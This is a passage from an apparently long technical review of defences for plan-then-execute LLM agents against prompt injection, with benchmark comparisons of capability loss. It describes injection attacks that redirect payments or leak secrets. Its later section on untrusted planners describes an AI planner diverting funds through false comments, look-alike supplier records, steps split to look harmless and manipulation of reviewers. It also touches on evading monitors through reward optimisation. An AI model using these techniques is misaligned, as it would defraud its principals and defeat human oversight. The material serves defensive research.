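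An attacker can also influence which branch runs, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. The attacker alters what the agent observes so that a check in the plan returns the wrong result, and the interpreter takes a branch written for a different situation. Branches for routine chores are the most exposed, because they appear in many plans and an attacker may have to fool only one check. Steering a plan written for a specific task, such as a transfer of funds, can take several coordinated deceptions. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screen with the web page's underlying code and having a second model check the first, but their attacks got past both defences.

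An agent can follow the right branch of its plan and still act on the wrong thing. In *Secure-CUA*, Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) attacked an agent whose program was supposed to upvote a particular forum post. In four of five runs, the agent downvoted a different post. The program ran as written, but it relied on a model to find the button on the screen, and the attacker's content made that model pick the wrong one.

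Choudhary and colleagues built a system that hides untrusted parts of the screen from both the model that plans each action and the model that finds the buttons. Before each action, the planner writes a short program that fixes what the agent will ask about the hidden parts and how it may use the answers. They prove that if every action respects these limits, so does any finite run, even against an attacker who adapts along the way. The proof assumes that someone has correctly marked everything an attacker could control, which in their experiments meant writing the marking rules by hand. It also allows outside content to supply any value the program asks for, so if the program takes the amount from an invoice, a false amount still respects the limits.

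Girrens and Wang use a stricter rule, which they check across the whole plan before running any of it. Each value has a level of trust, and each tool requires a minimum level. The plan passes only if, for every call,

**trust required by the tool ≤ lowest trust among its inputs and the conditions that led to the call**

This rule handles both corrupted values and branch steering, but if payments required trusted data, it would reject the invoice program. The amount comes from the invoice, and so does the answer to whether it is below £2,000. The rule would reject even a fixed £100 payment if it depended on that answer. On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded with the rule on, though only one type of attack was tested. When there was no attack, the rule reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because many legitimate tasks require acting on outside data.

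### Why noninterference is too strict

Besides making an agent do the wrong thing, an attacker may want it to reveal private data. The classical standard for preventing this is noninterference. Let Act(t) be the content that the attacker supplies during a run t, and Obs(t) the messages the attacker receives. Noninterference requires that for any two runs that differ only in the user's secrets,

**Act(t₁) = Act(t₂) ⟹ Obs(t₁) = Obs(t₂)**

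Someone who sends the same emails to two users with different secrets must get the same replies from both.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, prove a version of this for every program in a small language they designed for agents, including programs in which a model writes new code and runs it. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The theorems are about the same interpreter that runs their agents, so they apply to the working software and not only to a model on paper. The theorem allows one kind of leak, in which a secret affects whether a program finishes.

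CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and Garby and colleagues show why one matters. CaMeL's interpreter tags a variable as secret if the program changes it in a branch that depends on a secret. In a simplified version of their example, a variable called `rich` starts as "true" with a public tag, and the program changes it to "false" if the customer's balance is low. When the balance is high, the program doesn't change `rich`, so the variable keeps its public tag even though its value reveals that the balance is high.

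A useful agent often has to violate noninterference. Suppose Alice's assistant answers anyone's meeting requests with her calendar. The replies depend on her private data, as she intended, so noninterference fails. Designers can allow exceptions. Garby and colleagues' language has a command for treating untrusted data as trusted, and they prove that using it leaves the protection of secrets intact. Designers can also use a policy that lists what each task may release, but somebody has to write one for every task.

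### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses the plan's own behaviour as the standard, so it needs no separate policy. Its framework, PlanTERS, models a plan-then-execute agent in which a language model does the steps that need one, such as writing a summary, and a monitor allows or refuses every tool call. Unlike CaMeL's quarantined reader, this model can attempt its own calls between the planned steps, so the monitor has to stop them.

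The real agent is compared with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys injected text. Dongol took the idea from research on processors that run instructions before knowing whether they are needed. Such a processor is called "relatively secure" if running ahead leaks nothing that running the program in order wouldn't.

Two runs leak the difference between secrets σ₁ and σ₂ when

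**Sec(t₁) = σ₁, Sec(t₂) = σ₂, Act(t₁) = Act(t₂), Obs(t₁) ≠ Obs(t₂)**

where Sec(t) is the list of secrets in a run. In other words, the attacker supplies the same content both times and can tell the secrets apart from what comes back. The real agent is relatively secure if, for every such leak, the reference agent also has a leak between σ₁ and σ₂. The attacker may need to send the reference agent a different email to produce it.

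Dongol's simplest example is an agent that summarises an email for Alice. It looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. The plan sends nothing to anyone else, but the agent can also fetch web pages. An attacker sends an email instructing the agent to fetch an address on the attacker's site with the account number attached. If the agent does so, the attacker can tell one account number from another. No email could make the reference agent reveal that difference, so the real agent fails the comparison.

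The meeting assistant passes. Suppose an attacker sends an email that isn't a meeting request but contains the instruction "send your calendar", and the model obeys. Alice hadn't authorized this for that email, but the attacker learned nothing they couldn't have learned by asking for a meeting, since the reference agent would then have sent the same calendar.

Suppose the meeting assistant also has access to a password reset code left over from another task. The injected text contains an instruction to include the code in the reply. The reference agent sends the calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, but no email makes it send the code, so the real agent fails. This also shows that the previous verdict covered only one injected instruction, not everything an attacker might write to a meeting assistant.

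Dongol proves that any limit on what the reference agent can reveal, such as the calendar and nothing else, also holds for a relatively secure agent. A reviewer can therefore work out what the plan discloses without considering injections.

The definition can also be too weak. Suppose a plan lets anyone submit a guess at Alice's PIN and replies "right" or "wrong", and an injection makes the real agent send the whole PIN in a single reply. The real agent still counts as relatively secure because, for any two PINs, some guess would make the reference agent's replies differ. Under Dongol's stricter version, uniform relative security, the reference agent's input must be chosen without knowing the secrets, so the real agent does not count as secure.

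Removing a tool can even turn a pass into a failure. If a plan emails a secret to the attacker by design, an injection that leaks the same secret through a web address reveals nothing new, so the real agent passes. If the designer then removes the email tool, the reference agent no longer reveals the secret, and the leak through the web address makes the real agent fail.

### The fence theorem

A fence is a rule that takes tools away from the agent once it reads untrusted content. Dongol proves that an agent with a fence is relatively secure for every plan, provided that:

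1. The monitor withdraws every tool that injected text could make the model call, and does so at the first untrusted read.
2. Nothing gives those tools back.
3. Each injected instruction produces a single tool call. What the call contains may depend on the user's secrets.
4. The moments at which the model obeys follow a schedule fixed in advance, so they don't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers.
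5. The attacker sees the content and order of the calls that get through, but not their timing or the calls that the monitor refused.
6. The run ends. For agents that run indefinitely, the theorem instead requires that the model can't go on obeying injected text forever.

The attacker in the fifth condition also can't use a difference in the number of messages alone to tell two runs apart.

The proof matches each run of the real agent with a run of the reference agent. Before the first untrusted read, the model has no injected text in its context, so the two agents behave identically. Afterwards, the monitor silently blocks every injected call while the reference agent waits. Both runs take the same planned steps, and the monitor gives the same answer to each. Both runs therefore have the same secrets, attacker content and visible messages. This is also enough to prove uniform relative security,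 so the PIN problem doesn't arise.

The position of the fence matters because the model can act on an injected instruction at any point after reading it. Dongol compares three plans that use an explicit lock to withdraw the message-sending tool.

| Order of steps | What an injected call can send |
|---|---|
| Read email, read secret, lock | The secret, in the gap before the lock |
| Read email, lock, read secret | Anything private already in the agent's memory |
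| Lock, read email, read secret | Nothing |

With an automatic fence, the monitor withdraws the tools as it allows the read, before the email reaches the model.

Other examples show why the conditions are needed. In one, a loop restores the agent's tools for each new report while an old email is still in the model's context, and the model then follows the email's instructions. Starting a fresh session with an empty context for each report prevents this. In another, the injected text produces a small program instead of a single call. The program calls no tools, but it copies a secret into a variable that the plan later sends. The fence can't stop this leak because the secret leaves through a planned call. Running such programs in a sandbox and discarding whatever they write restores the guarantee, provided the fence covers reads as well as calls.

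A fenced tool is unavailable to the plan as well as to the attacker. This doesn't affect the summarising agent, because its plan never fetches a web page. But the invoice agent has to pay after reading the invoice, so fencing its payment tool would prevent it from doing its job.

### Approvals and tags

Asking the user is one way to keep a tool available, but it matters what the user approves. Suppose Alice approves a reply, and the monitor then allows the next message, whatever it contains. An injected message can use up her approval first, sending private data and causing the monitor to refuse her real reply. Dongol proves that if the monitor instead allows only the exact reply Alice approved, the agent is relatively secure against injected messages, as long as the attacker can't see timing. An attacker who can see timing may learn whether some private data is identical to the approved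 reply, because an injected copy would go out slightly early.

Dongol also models a quarantined reader with no tools, as in CaMeL, and shows that branch steering can still leak private data. The agent tags Alice's notes as private, and the monitor refuses to send anything with that tag. Under the plan, the agent asks the reader a question and sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Both numbers are public, so the monitor allows either one. But injected text can make the reader's answer depend on what the notes contain, so the attacker learns something about them from the number. CaMeL has a strict mode that also tracks the conditions behind each action and is designed to close this channel, but Dongol has not modelled it.

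### What the proofs leave out

Dongol's proofs run to about 31,600 lines in 89 files for Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, and include verdicts on 25 example agents. Anthropic's Claude helped to generate the theorems and proofs, and Isabelle checked every proof, so the conclusions follow from the definitions. The proofs don't show that the definitions describe a real agent, and the framework lists seven assumptions that a deployment has to meet. One is that a fresh session erases what the model has read. An assistant with long-term memory can break this assumption, because an injected instruction saved in one conversation may come back in the next.

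The framework concerns leaks, so it doesn't cover harmful actions that reveal nothing. Suppose the white text in the invoice makes an agent pay £1,840 to account 5521. The criminal receives the same payment whatever the firm's secrets are, so nothing leaks, and the agent can still be relatively secure. A fence around the payment tool would block that payment, but the theorem doesn't cover such payments.

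Dongol also leaves out side channels beyond those modelled, groups of agents, and tools whose reply depends on the query, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. Ordinary agents, whose model chooses every call as it goes, are also excluded because they have no plan fixed before the first untrusted read, and so no reference agent to compare them with.

The proofs also don't show that the plan is correct. If the planner mistakenly includes the reset code in every meeting reply, the reference agent sends it too, so the real agent still passes.

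All of these results assume an honest planner, which is their main limitation. Girrens and Wang exclude alignment failures from their threat model, and Dongol lists an untrusted planner as outside the guarantee. A dishonest planner could pay an accomplice by writing account 5521 into the plan. Control-flow integrity would protect that plan from interference. Girrens and Wang's rule would treat the account number as trusted because it came from the planner, and Dongol's reference agent would make the payment.

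An agent that does nothing also satisfies each of these security properties. An empty plan has control-flow integrity, and an agent that never sends a message satisfies noninterference. A monitor that refuses every call makes any agent relatively secure, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and can't do anything either. Dongol therefore advises checking separately whether the agent completes its tasks.

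## How much capability is lost when the plan comes before the observations?

Researchers measure how much capability is lost with a fixed plan by giving the same tasks to an ordinary agent, which looks at the result of each action before choosing the next. A planner that works in advance can do worse than this agent in three ways, all of which the invoice program illustrates.

- **Missing observations.** The program asks for the total "in pounds", but the planner hasn't seen that this month's invoice is in euros.
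- **Unwritten knowledge.** The firm's standing instructions may warn that Northgate sometimes sends the same invoice twice. The planner has read them, but if it doesn't write a check for duplicates into the program, the interpreter will pay twice.
- **Unused branches.** A careful planner could add branches for euros, duplicates and invoices split over two emails. On most days none of them would run, but the firm would still pay for the tokens and the bookkeeper would still have to read them.

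### Planning a whole computer task in advance

Missing observations matter most for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Foerster and colleagues tested CaMeL-NOVA, their version of CaMeL for such agents, on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in desktop applications such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. Many task descriptions are a single sentence, and the planner has to write a complete program from that sentence without even knowing whether a browser is open.

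One task is "Browse the natural products database," which refers to a page on drugs.com, where the browser is already open. A search of the site doesn't return a link with that title because the page is inside a list of drug categories. Someone looking at the screen could find it by trying a few links. A planner that can't see the screen tends to leave the site and search the web, where it may find a different database that it remembers from training. To address this, Foerster and colleagues added general advice to the planner's prompt, such as exploring the current site before leaving it.

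The prompt also contains routines that most tasks need, such as closing cookie banners and looking for a button under several descriptions. Before each click, the program has to check that the screen matches what the planner expected. All this makes the plans long, with an average of 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo, where the tools are functions such as `send_email`. On AgentDojo, about four-fifths of the branch conditions depend only on values inside the plan, while in the computer tasks about nine-tenths depend on what the agent sees or on whether an earlier action worked.

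The extra guidance and branches were necessary. With a generic prompt and no verification step, the plans averaged 11.3 branches, and the agent completed 11 of 60 tasks given three attempts at each. With CaMeL-NOVA's full method, it completed 35.

### One attempt or five

Foerster and colleagues report that CaMeL-NOVA keeps up to 57% of large models' performance and improves small models' performance by up to 19%. Both figures compare results from several attempts with results from one.

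The 57% comes from an experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without any defence, and with a limit of 15 steps, Claude solved 109 tasks when given one attempt at each. CaMeL-NOVA then tried the same 109 tasks with Claude reading the screen. It solved 31 (28.4%) on the first attempt and 62 (56.9%) within five attempts.

| Model reading the screen | Tasks | One attempt | Three attempts | Five attempts |
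|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The 109 it solved undefended | 28.4% | 52.3% | 56.9% |
| OpenCUA-32B | The 76 it solved undefended | 28.9% | 48.7% | 63.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | The 60 it solved undefended | 41.7% | 58.3% | 65.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | All 339 with an automatic check | 15.0% | 22.7% | Not tested |

Foerster and colleagues describe the best-of-five score as an upper bound, because it assumes that something can identify the successful attempt. They point out that the planner can write several plans in parallel, since no plan depends on another's failure. But a user would need to know which plan will work before running it, because five attempts to pay Northgate's invoice could result in five payments.

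The one-attempt figure, however, probably overstates the loss. The 109 tasks are those that Claude solved in a single undefended run, and it would presumably have failed some of them in a second. The count also leaves out any task that CaMeL-NOVA could solve and undefended Claude could not.

The results for UI-TARS, a small open model trained to operate computers, avoid this problem because they cover the whole benchmark. On its own, UI-TARS solved 60 of the 339 tasks that OSWorld can check automatically, or 17.7%. With CaMeL-NOVA, it solved 51 on the first attempt and 77 within three attempts. OSWorld also counts 30 other tasks as successes by default, which raises the undefended score to 24.4% of 369 tasks and the three-attempt score to 29.0%. The reported 19% gain is the relative increase from the first of these scores to the second. When both are limited to one attempt, UI-TARS scores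 22.0% with CaMeL-NOVA, slightly below the 24.4% it scores without it.

Even that comparison favours CaMeL-NOVA, because a much larger model, GPT-5, wrote its plans, whereas the undefended UI-TARS did its own planning. The planner mattered far more than the model reading the screen. On the 60 tasks that UI-TARS had solved, using Claude instead to read the screen raised the five-attempt score only from 65.0% to 68.3%. Foerster and colleagues also tried nine planners on 17 of those tasks. With five attempts, GPT-5 solved 12 and Grok-4 solved 10, while none of the others solved more than six. Weaker planners left out fallback branches, and some wrote nearly the same plan every time, so further attempts rarely helped. GPT-5 led only because of its later attempts, since on the first it solved just three tasks, fewer than Grok-4. All nine planners date from 2025, and stronger models would probably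 write plans that cover more cases.

### What unused branches cost

Despite its unused fallbacks, CaMeL-NOVA used only 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent on the 17 tasks. The planner writes each plan only once, but its long programs still accounted for $3.90 of the $5.40 that the defended runs cost.

A planner that chooses one action at a time, as in FIDES, doesn't need most of these branches. Foerster and colleagues also built a version like this, and gave its planner the yes-or-no results of its checks. It used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent and cost $76.07, because every call to the planner included the full history of the task.

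The step-by-step planner was also no more successful. On the 60 UI-TARS tasks it solved 33.3% on the first attempt and 66.7% within five attempts, compared with 41.7% and 65.0% for the version that planned everything in advance. It ran many more times but still couldn't see the screen. It found out only whether its guesses about the screen were right, so planning again was of little use because it had almost no new information.

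### Planning again before every action

In Secure-CUA, the system that Choudhary and colleagues built to hide untrusted content, the planner does learn something new at each step. It sees the rest of the screen, including menus, buttons and the labels on forms, with numbered boxes over the hidden parts. It then writes a short program for the next action only, called a transaction. Suppose the firm's accounting website displays Northgate's invoice, and box 7 covers the text of the invoice. The transaction might be:

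```
amount = query(7, "What is the total due, in pounds?", float)
if amount < 2000:
    emit(Click("the Pay button below the invoice"))
else:
    emit(Click("the Request approval button below the invoice"))
```

A separate model takes the content under box 7 and returns a number. The interpreter chooses the branch, the browser clicks, and the planner receives the next screen with its untrusted parts covered. The planner doesn't have to predict what the payment page will look like, because it receives that page before planning for it.

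Choudhary and colleagues tested Secure-CUA on 400 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark built on working copies of websites. The tasks came from a forum, a shop, the shop's administration pages and the code-hosting site GitLab. With three 2026 models and five runs of each task, Secure-CUA succeeded 53.55% of the time. An ordinary agent without the defence succeeded 55.12% of the time, and a CaMeL-style agent that planned the whole task in advance succeeded 13.17% of the time.

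The average loss was 1.57 points, but results differed widely between models. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Secure-CUA scored higher than the ordinary agent on all four sites, by 20.4 points on the shop's administration pages. With Claude Opus 5, it scored up to 13.4 points lower. Choudhary and colleagues suggest that splitting up the reading leaves the planner with less to process on crowded pages, which may help some models more than others.

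Covering so much of the screen reduces capability only slightly because most actions don't depend on what is covered. Only 19.6% of transactions included a question about hidden content. For the rest, the site's own buttons and labels were enough. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, found a similar result with a system that shows the model one page element at a time, without the text of the others. On 1,091 real webpages, this isolation disrupted only 3.7% of tasks.

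The 40-point gap between Secure-CUA and the CaMeL-style agent overstates the benefit of replanning. The CaMeL-style agent always used GPT-5 as its planner, while Secure-CUA used newer models. The CaMeL-style agent's planner also never saw any part of the screen, trusted or not. The experiment can't separate the effects of a better planner, a partial view of the screen and replanning.

### What repeated planning does to the guarantee

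An agent that plans the whole task in advance writes one plan from r, the request and other trusted material, and every run follows a path through that plan. In Secure-CUA, the planner writes a new program, Pₜ, at each step t:

**Pₜ = plan(r, vₜ, hₜ)**

Here vₜ is the visible part of the screen and hₜ is a record of earlier steps with the retrieved text removed. Each action must follow one of the paths through Pₜ, so control-flow integrity holds for that action. It no longer holds for the whole task, because no single plan covers it.

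An attacker still can't write instructions into Pₜ, but can influence which programs the planner writes next. If white text makes the reader report a total of £5,000, the agent clicks "Request approval" and arrives at a different page, and the planner writes its next transaction for that page. In the original invoice program, by contrast, the planner had decided what would happen in this case before anyone opened the invoice. Choudhary and colleagues' proof shows only that each step stayed within the limits set for it.

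Repeated questions can also add up, because each answer may change which program comes next. Foerster and colleagues noticed a related problem in their step-by-step version, where a planner that kept questioning the same hidden variable could eventually learn everything in it. They limited each run to 15 screen actions and 70 calls, and each variable to five uses.

A planner that writes its whole plan in advance never sees the screen, so nothing on the screen can hijack it. Secure-CUA's planner reads everything that isn't covered, so its guarantee also depends on the hand-written marking rules, of which there were between 18 and 123 per site. In a similar system called Untrusted Content Masking, a single mislabelled element raised the success rate of attacks from 0% to 6%, according to Iqbal.

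As with FIDES, a person can't approve a complete plan before the agent starts, only a series of up to 50 transactions.

### Documentation in place of observation

Another way to reduce the loss is to tell the planner in advance what it would otherwise have to see. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, do this with an agent called Baya. Before it handles any requests, they build a documented set of operations for each website, such as searching for a product or posting a comment. The documentation gives the inputs, the format of the output, what has to happen first and which errors can occur. Baya then works in four steps:

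1. A coding agent searches the documentation for the operations that the task needs. GitLab alone has more than 1,000, too many to load at once.
2. It writes a Python program that uses them, with no access to the website.
3. It tests the program against simulated replies from the website.
4. A separate process runs the program on the live site. If the program fails, the coding agent receives an error message and may revise it, up to three times.

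Using three models, Chow and colleagues compared Baya with two ordinary agents on 581 WebArena tasks. One agent could only use a browser. The other could also use the same operations and documentation as Baya.

| Experiment | Agent | Success | Tokens per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choudhary and colleagues | Ordinary agent | 55.12% | 375,000 | 141 seconds |
| | CaMeL-style agent | 13.17% | 182,000 | 408 seconds |
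| | Secure-CUA | 53.55% | 414,000 | 426 seconds |
| Chow and colleagues | Ordinary agent, browser only | 55.1% | 162,000 | 60 seconds |
| | Ordinary agent, browser and operations | 66.7% | 673,000 | 87 seconds |
| | Baya | 77.8% | 1,370,000 | 327 seconds |

The two experiments used different tasks and models, so their scores can be compared only within each experiment. Still, Baya shows that planning in advance doesn't have to lower performance. An agent that wrote its program without seeing the website did better than one that had the same documentation and could look at every page.

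Baya also had advantages unrelated to when it planned. It could test its program and try again after an error, while the ordinary agents had to stop after 30 steps. It used about twice as many tokens as the better of the two ordinary agents and cost $0.70 per task, compared with $0.34. A firm could recover some of the extra cost by reusing programs, since next month's Northgate invoice needs the same program.

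The result also depended on the model and the site. Baya's overall lead over the better ordinary agent was 22.9 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 2.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna. On the shop's administration pages, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 89.3% as an ordinary agent and 78.7% with Baya. Some jobs are easier to do on the screen than through a program. A customer can repeat an old order by clicking "Reorder", whereas a program has to find the customer's orders, create a cart, add the item, supply the addresses and submit the order. In a security test on the forum, Baya with Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 61.1% of users' tasks, while the ordinary agent with the same operations completed 91.7%. None of the attacks succeeded against either one.

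The documentation takes a lot of work. Chow and colleagues built it by hand for four sites. The forum's programming interface covered only about a third of the tasks, so they had to write code that operated the browser for the rest. Official documentation can also be wrong. The shop's documentation said product options were optional, but adding clothes to the cart fails without a size and colour. Somebody also has to update the documentation and code when a site changes, and the costs in the table don't include this labour.

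Error messages can carry a little information from the website to the planner. Girrens and Wang prevented this by never asking for a second plan. Chow and colleagues allow the messages, but require that they come from the trusted code behind each operation and contain no content from the site. A message may indicate that a quantity is missing, but it may not include a product review. If a website breaks this rule by repeating a user's text in an error, the guarantee fails.

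The loss can depend heavily on the form of the plan. In an earlier version of Baya, the planner wrote a structured list of operations, with their inputs, order and conditions, and a fixed program carried them out. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this version averaged 66.9% across the four sites, compared with 82.4% for the version that writes Python. The biggest losses were on the two shopping sites, where tasks often involve filtering and ranking long lists of results. The model seems to have been able to work out how to process the results, but the format gave it only limited ways to express that. The list-based version also used about a seventh as many tokens, so some of the difference may come from the extra work put into each Python program.

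WebArena's tasks favor planning in advance. According to an earlier analysis that Chow and colleagues cite, an ordinary program with no language model could do 81% of them. The other 19% need a model to interpret some text, but none requires the agent to discover its instructions as it works. Baya could not carry out a request such as "do whatever Northgate's email asks", but the benchmark contains none like it. Chow and colleagues recommend ordinary agents for such tasks, for sites that change often, and for work across many unfamiliar sites.

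People can fill some of these gaps. In *Plover*, an agent tried 38 difficult computer tasks on its own and fell short on 26. The researchers then reran those 26 with a person who could edit the plan, give advice in words or mark the right spot on a screenshot. The planner revised only the remaining steps, so finished work was kept. With about two interventions per task, 17 of the 26 became complete successes and six became partial ones. Some might have succeeded on a second try without help, as many of CaMeL-NOVA's tasks did.

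### Planners and coders

Programmers often split an agent for a different reason, to get better code. Since 2024, the open-source coding tool Aider has let an "architect" model describe a change and an "editor" model write it into the files.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested many planner-coder pairs. The planner read a programming problem and wrote a short numbered plan without code, and the coder then wrote the program. When the planner and coder were different models, the pair did at least as well as the matching single-model pair in 27 of 44 comparisons. On 175 problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, GPT-5.6 Sol planning for the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B scored 71.05%, compared with 66.86% when GPT-5.6 Sol did both jobs. The experiment switched off the models' optional thinking modes, so it doesn't show how well they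 would do with thinking on.

These results don't show that a plan written in advance is enough by itself. A programming puzzle contains everything the planner needs, so there are no observations to miss. Unlike the Markovian models of Viteri and colleagues, the coder also received the original problem, so it could recover anything the plan left out.

Work on existing software is closer to what agents do. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) tested two models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported on GitHub. They asked the models to write a repair plan before changing any code, then follow it in the same conversation. Success rates rose by 1.8 to 2.4 percentage points in two coding tools, which is only 9 to 12 more problems each time. Planning was added to the usual allowance of 100 turns, so extra effort may explain some of the gain. They also report larger gains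 from varying which model wrote the plan, but the planners included stronger models.

Starting the coder in a fresh context might help further. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (2026) describes a system whose planner and coder keep separate conversations. When one agent does both jobs, the code it is editing fills its context, and its next step tends to be another small edit, even if the design needs rethinking. This is a plausible reason to separate them, but the effect on success may be small, since agents in the handovers KC and Budathoki measured did about as well with a written summary as with the full log.

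In coding agents, too, the planner usually reads the code before it plans, and the coder can ask for a new plan. In the agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), the planner writes a file that lists the goal, the files to change, the steps, the risks and how to verify the result, and the user approves it. If a failed test reveals a deeper problem, the agent calls the planner again and shows it the current state of the code. This avoids most of the loss from missing observations, but it gives up control-flow integrity, since an instruction hidden in a downloaded file could reach the planner and change the plan.

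## What can an overseer conclude from the plan if the planner is not trusted?

Now suppose the planner might not be on the firm's side. Training may have left it with aims its developers didn't intend, so that it would divert money from the firm if it could do so unnoticed. The bookkeeper reads its plan before the executor starts.

If the separation works, the bookkeeper can be sure that the planner's unwritten reasoning affects the executor only through the words of the plan. The planner can get the money sent to account 5521 only by writing something in the plan that leads the executor to send it there.

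A bookkeeper can learn from the plan how the planner can influence a payment, but not whether the payment is safe. Even if the plan contains no hidden message, the bookkeeper can read every word of it and still approve a theft.

### How a readable plan can lead to a harmful action

The planner might lie about what a step is for. Suppose the program contains these lines:

```
# Northgate confirmed its new details by phone this morning
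account = saved_account("Northgate Papers")
pay(account, 1840)
```

The comment is false, and "Northgate Papers", with an extra s, is a record that an accomplice added to the supplier list last year. The interpreter skips comments, so the first line can affect only the bookkeeper, not the payment. A reviewer who doesn't trust the planner should therefore ignore the reasons it gives and check each operation against records that the planner can't edit. Software could help by deleting comments before the review and showing the real account number beside each supplier's name.

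A plan can also be truthful and still do harm that the reader doesn't foresee. Suppose Northgate's next invoice is in euros, and the plan includes the step "Sell a euro call option and collect the £300 fee." The bookkeeper may think this helps offset the cost of the invoice. But the seller of such an option has to supply euros at a fixed price if the buyer asks, which the buyer will do when the euro has risen. The invoice also costs more when the euro rises, so the firm would lose twice, and the loss on the option has no upper limit. A finance director would notice this risk, but if the planner understands a subject better than any available reviewer, there may be nobody who would notice the harm in its plan.

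Another possibility is that the plan leaves the harmful choice to the executor. Suppose the plan is "Pay Northgate what we owe them, using the most suitable account," and the executor is a capable language model. Let p(a | P) be the probability that the executor takes action a when it receives plan P, and q(a | P) the probability that the bookkeeper would give that action after reading P. The independence condition concerns only p. The bookkeeper's approval means something only if, for every action that matters,

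**q(a | P) ≈ p(a | P)**

The bookkeeper may be 99% sure that the money will go to the account on file, even though an executor with its own aims will pay account 5521 every time. If the executor is another copy of the planner's model, the two may well have the same aims. If they do, the planner can leave the plan vague and rely on the executor to act on those aims, without sending it a secret message.

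Using an ordinary program as the executor removes this discretion but makes the plan longer, and an overseer reading hundreds of lines is more likely to miss a small detail such as an extra "s".

Finally, the planner can divide a harmful job into steps that look harmless. Over one week, it might send the executor three tasks:

1. On Monday, add a new supplier called NP Supplies, with account 5521.
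2. On Tuesday, merge the records for NP Supplies and Northgate Paper, keeping the newer bank details.
3. On Friday, pay Northgate's invoice to the account on file.

Firms routinely add suppliers, merge duplicate records and pay invoices, so an executor that sees one task at a time has no reason to object. A single agent doing the whole job would have processed all three steps together, and a well-trained one might have refused because of their combined effect. Separating the planner from the executor removes that safeguard, so the overseer has to read the three tasks together, even though they arrived on different days.

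### The reader as the first executor

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the idea that a planner is safe because it can't act. He argued in 2021 that every output of an AI has effects in the world. In his view, a powerful misaligned system that can start a chain of events ending in harm is dangerous even if its designers think of it as only solving intellectual problems. A defender of his position applied this to plans, arguing that separating planning from execution just makes people the first part of the hardware that executes the plan.

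In the invoice case, the planner might write, "Northgate will stop deliveries at noon unless we pay. The bank's system is down, so please phone the transfer through to account 5521." If the bookkeeper makes the call, the money will have been sent before the executor has done anything.

One reply is that people can reject a plan. If a planner is asked how to make as many paperclips as possible, and the first step of its plan is to persuade the operator that paperclips are the best thing in the world, the operator can stop reading and not run it. Yudkowsky's defender thought this scenario unrealistic because a competent planner can predict when such an argument won't work, and will then write something else. If the argument does work on whoever reads it, it is too late to stop reading.

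The disagreement then turned to what the planner is searching for. There are two possibilities:

**P₁ = the plan with the best result if someone carries it out**

**P₂ = the plan with the best result if someone reads it**

A planner that searches for P₁ assumes the plan will run, so it has no reason to manipulate the reader. The critic saw no reason to think a planner would search for P₂ merely because it shows its plans to people. The defender answered that the difference between the two searches would not last, because people correct the planner when they notice a manipulative plan, and those corrections select for plans that do well when people read them.

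The defender in this exchange is right that showing someone a plan is itself an action, but how dangerous it is depends on how well the planner can predict its readers and how much room the plan gives it to influence them. A program made up of a few permitted operations, with no comments, gives the planner little room to persuade anyone. Yudkowsky accepted something similar for mathematics, saying that an AI that only output machine-checkable proofs, and never had to explain them to anyone, seemed much easier to build safely. But he knew of no proof that would protect the world from other people's dangerous AI. A restricted program is enough for the more modest goal of paying invoices.

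### Planners that aim for approval

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objects to building a planner whose goal is to have an evaluator rate its plans highly. Such a planner benefits from the evaluator's mistakes as much as from good planning, so it will look for both. Let V(P) be how good a plan really is and e(P) the evaluator's error. The planner chooses the plan with the highest

**score(P) = V(P) + e(P)**

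and a high score may come from either term. Suppose V and e are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The best-scoring of 1,000 plans will then score about 4.6 points on average but be worth only about 2.3. That is disappointing, but still much better than a plan chosen at random.

Turner is concerned about evaluators whose errors are less regular. The bookkeeper may judge most plans sensibly but approve any payment to a supplier whose name looks right. A planner that finds this blind spot gains more from exploiting it than from improving the plan, and a more capable planner is more likely to find it.

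The alternative is a planner whose own goal is for Northgate to receive the right amount. It has no reason to look for the bookkeeper's blind spots, so the review can be imperfect. A critic replied that developers would have to solve the same problem to get such a planner, because they have to judge its plans during training and may instil the wrong values if they reward plans that only look good. A supporter of Turner's view answered that an approval-seeking planner would still be worse, because people would have to restrain it every time it ran. The two ended up agreeing that the choice between the two kinds of planner wasn't obvious, and that evaluation would work best if people could see why the planner had chosen a plan.

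If developers train a planner by rewarding plans that would succeed, they will get plans that involve theft whenever theft works, but if they reward only plans that reviewers like, they reward manipulating the reviewers. One suggestion is to require a plan to satisfy many different evaluators, in the hope that they don't all miss the same problems. Another is to test for manipulation directly, by predicting whether reading a plan would make the reviewer more favourable to later plans. Both would help against crude manipulation, but somebody has to build the evaluators and the predictor, which can also miss problems.

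Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses a similar incentive in agents that are rewarded for finishing a task and penalized when a monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. In a simple version, let G be the extra reward from breaking the rule, d the probability that the monitor notices, and C the penalty. Breaking the rule pays when

**G > d × C**

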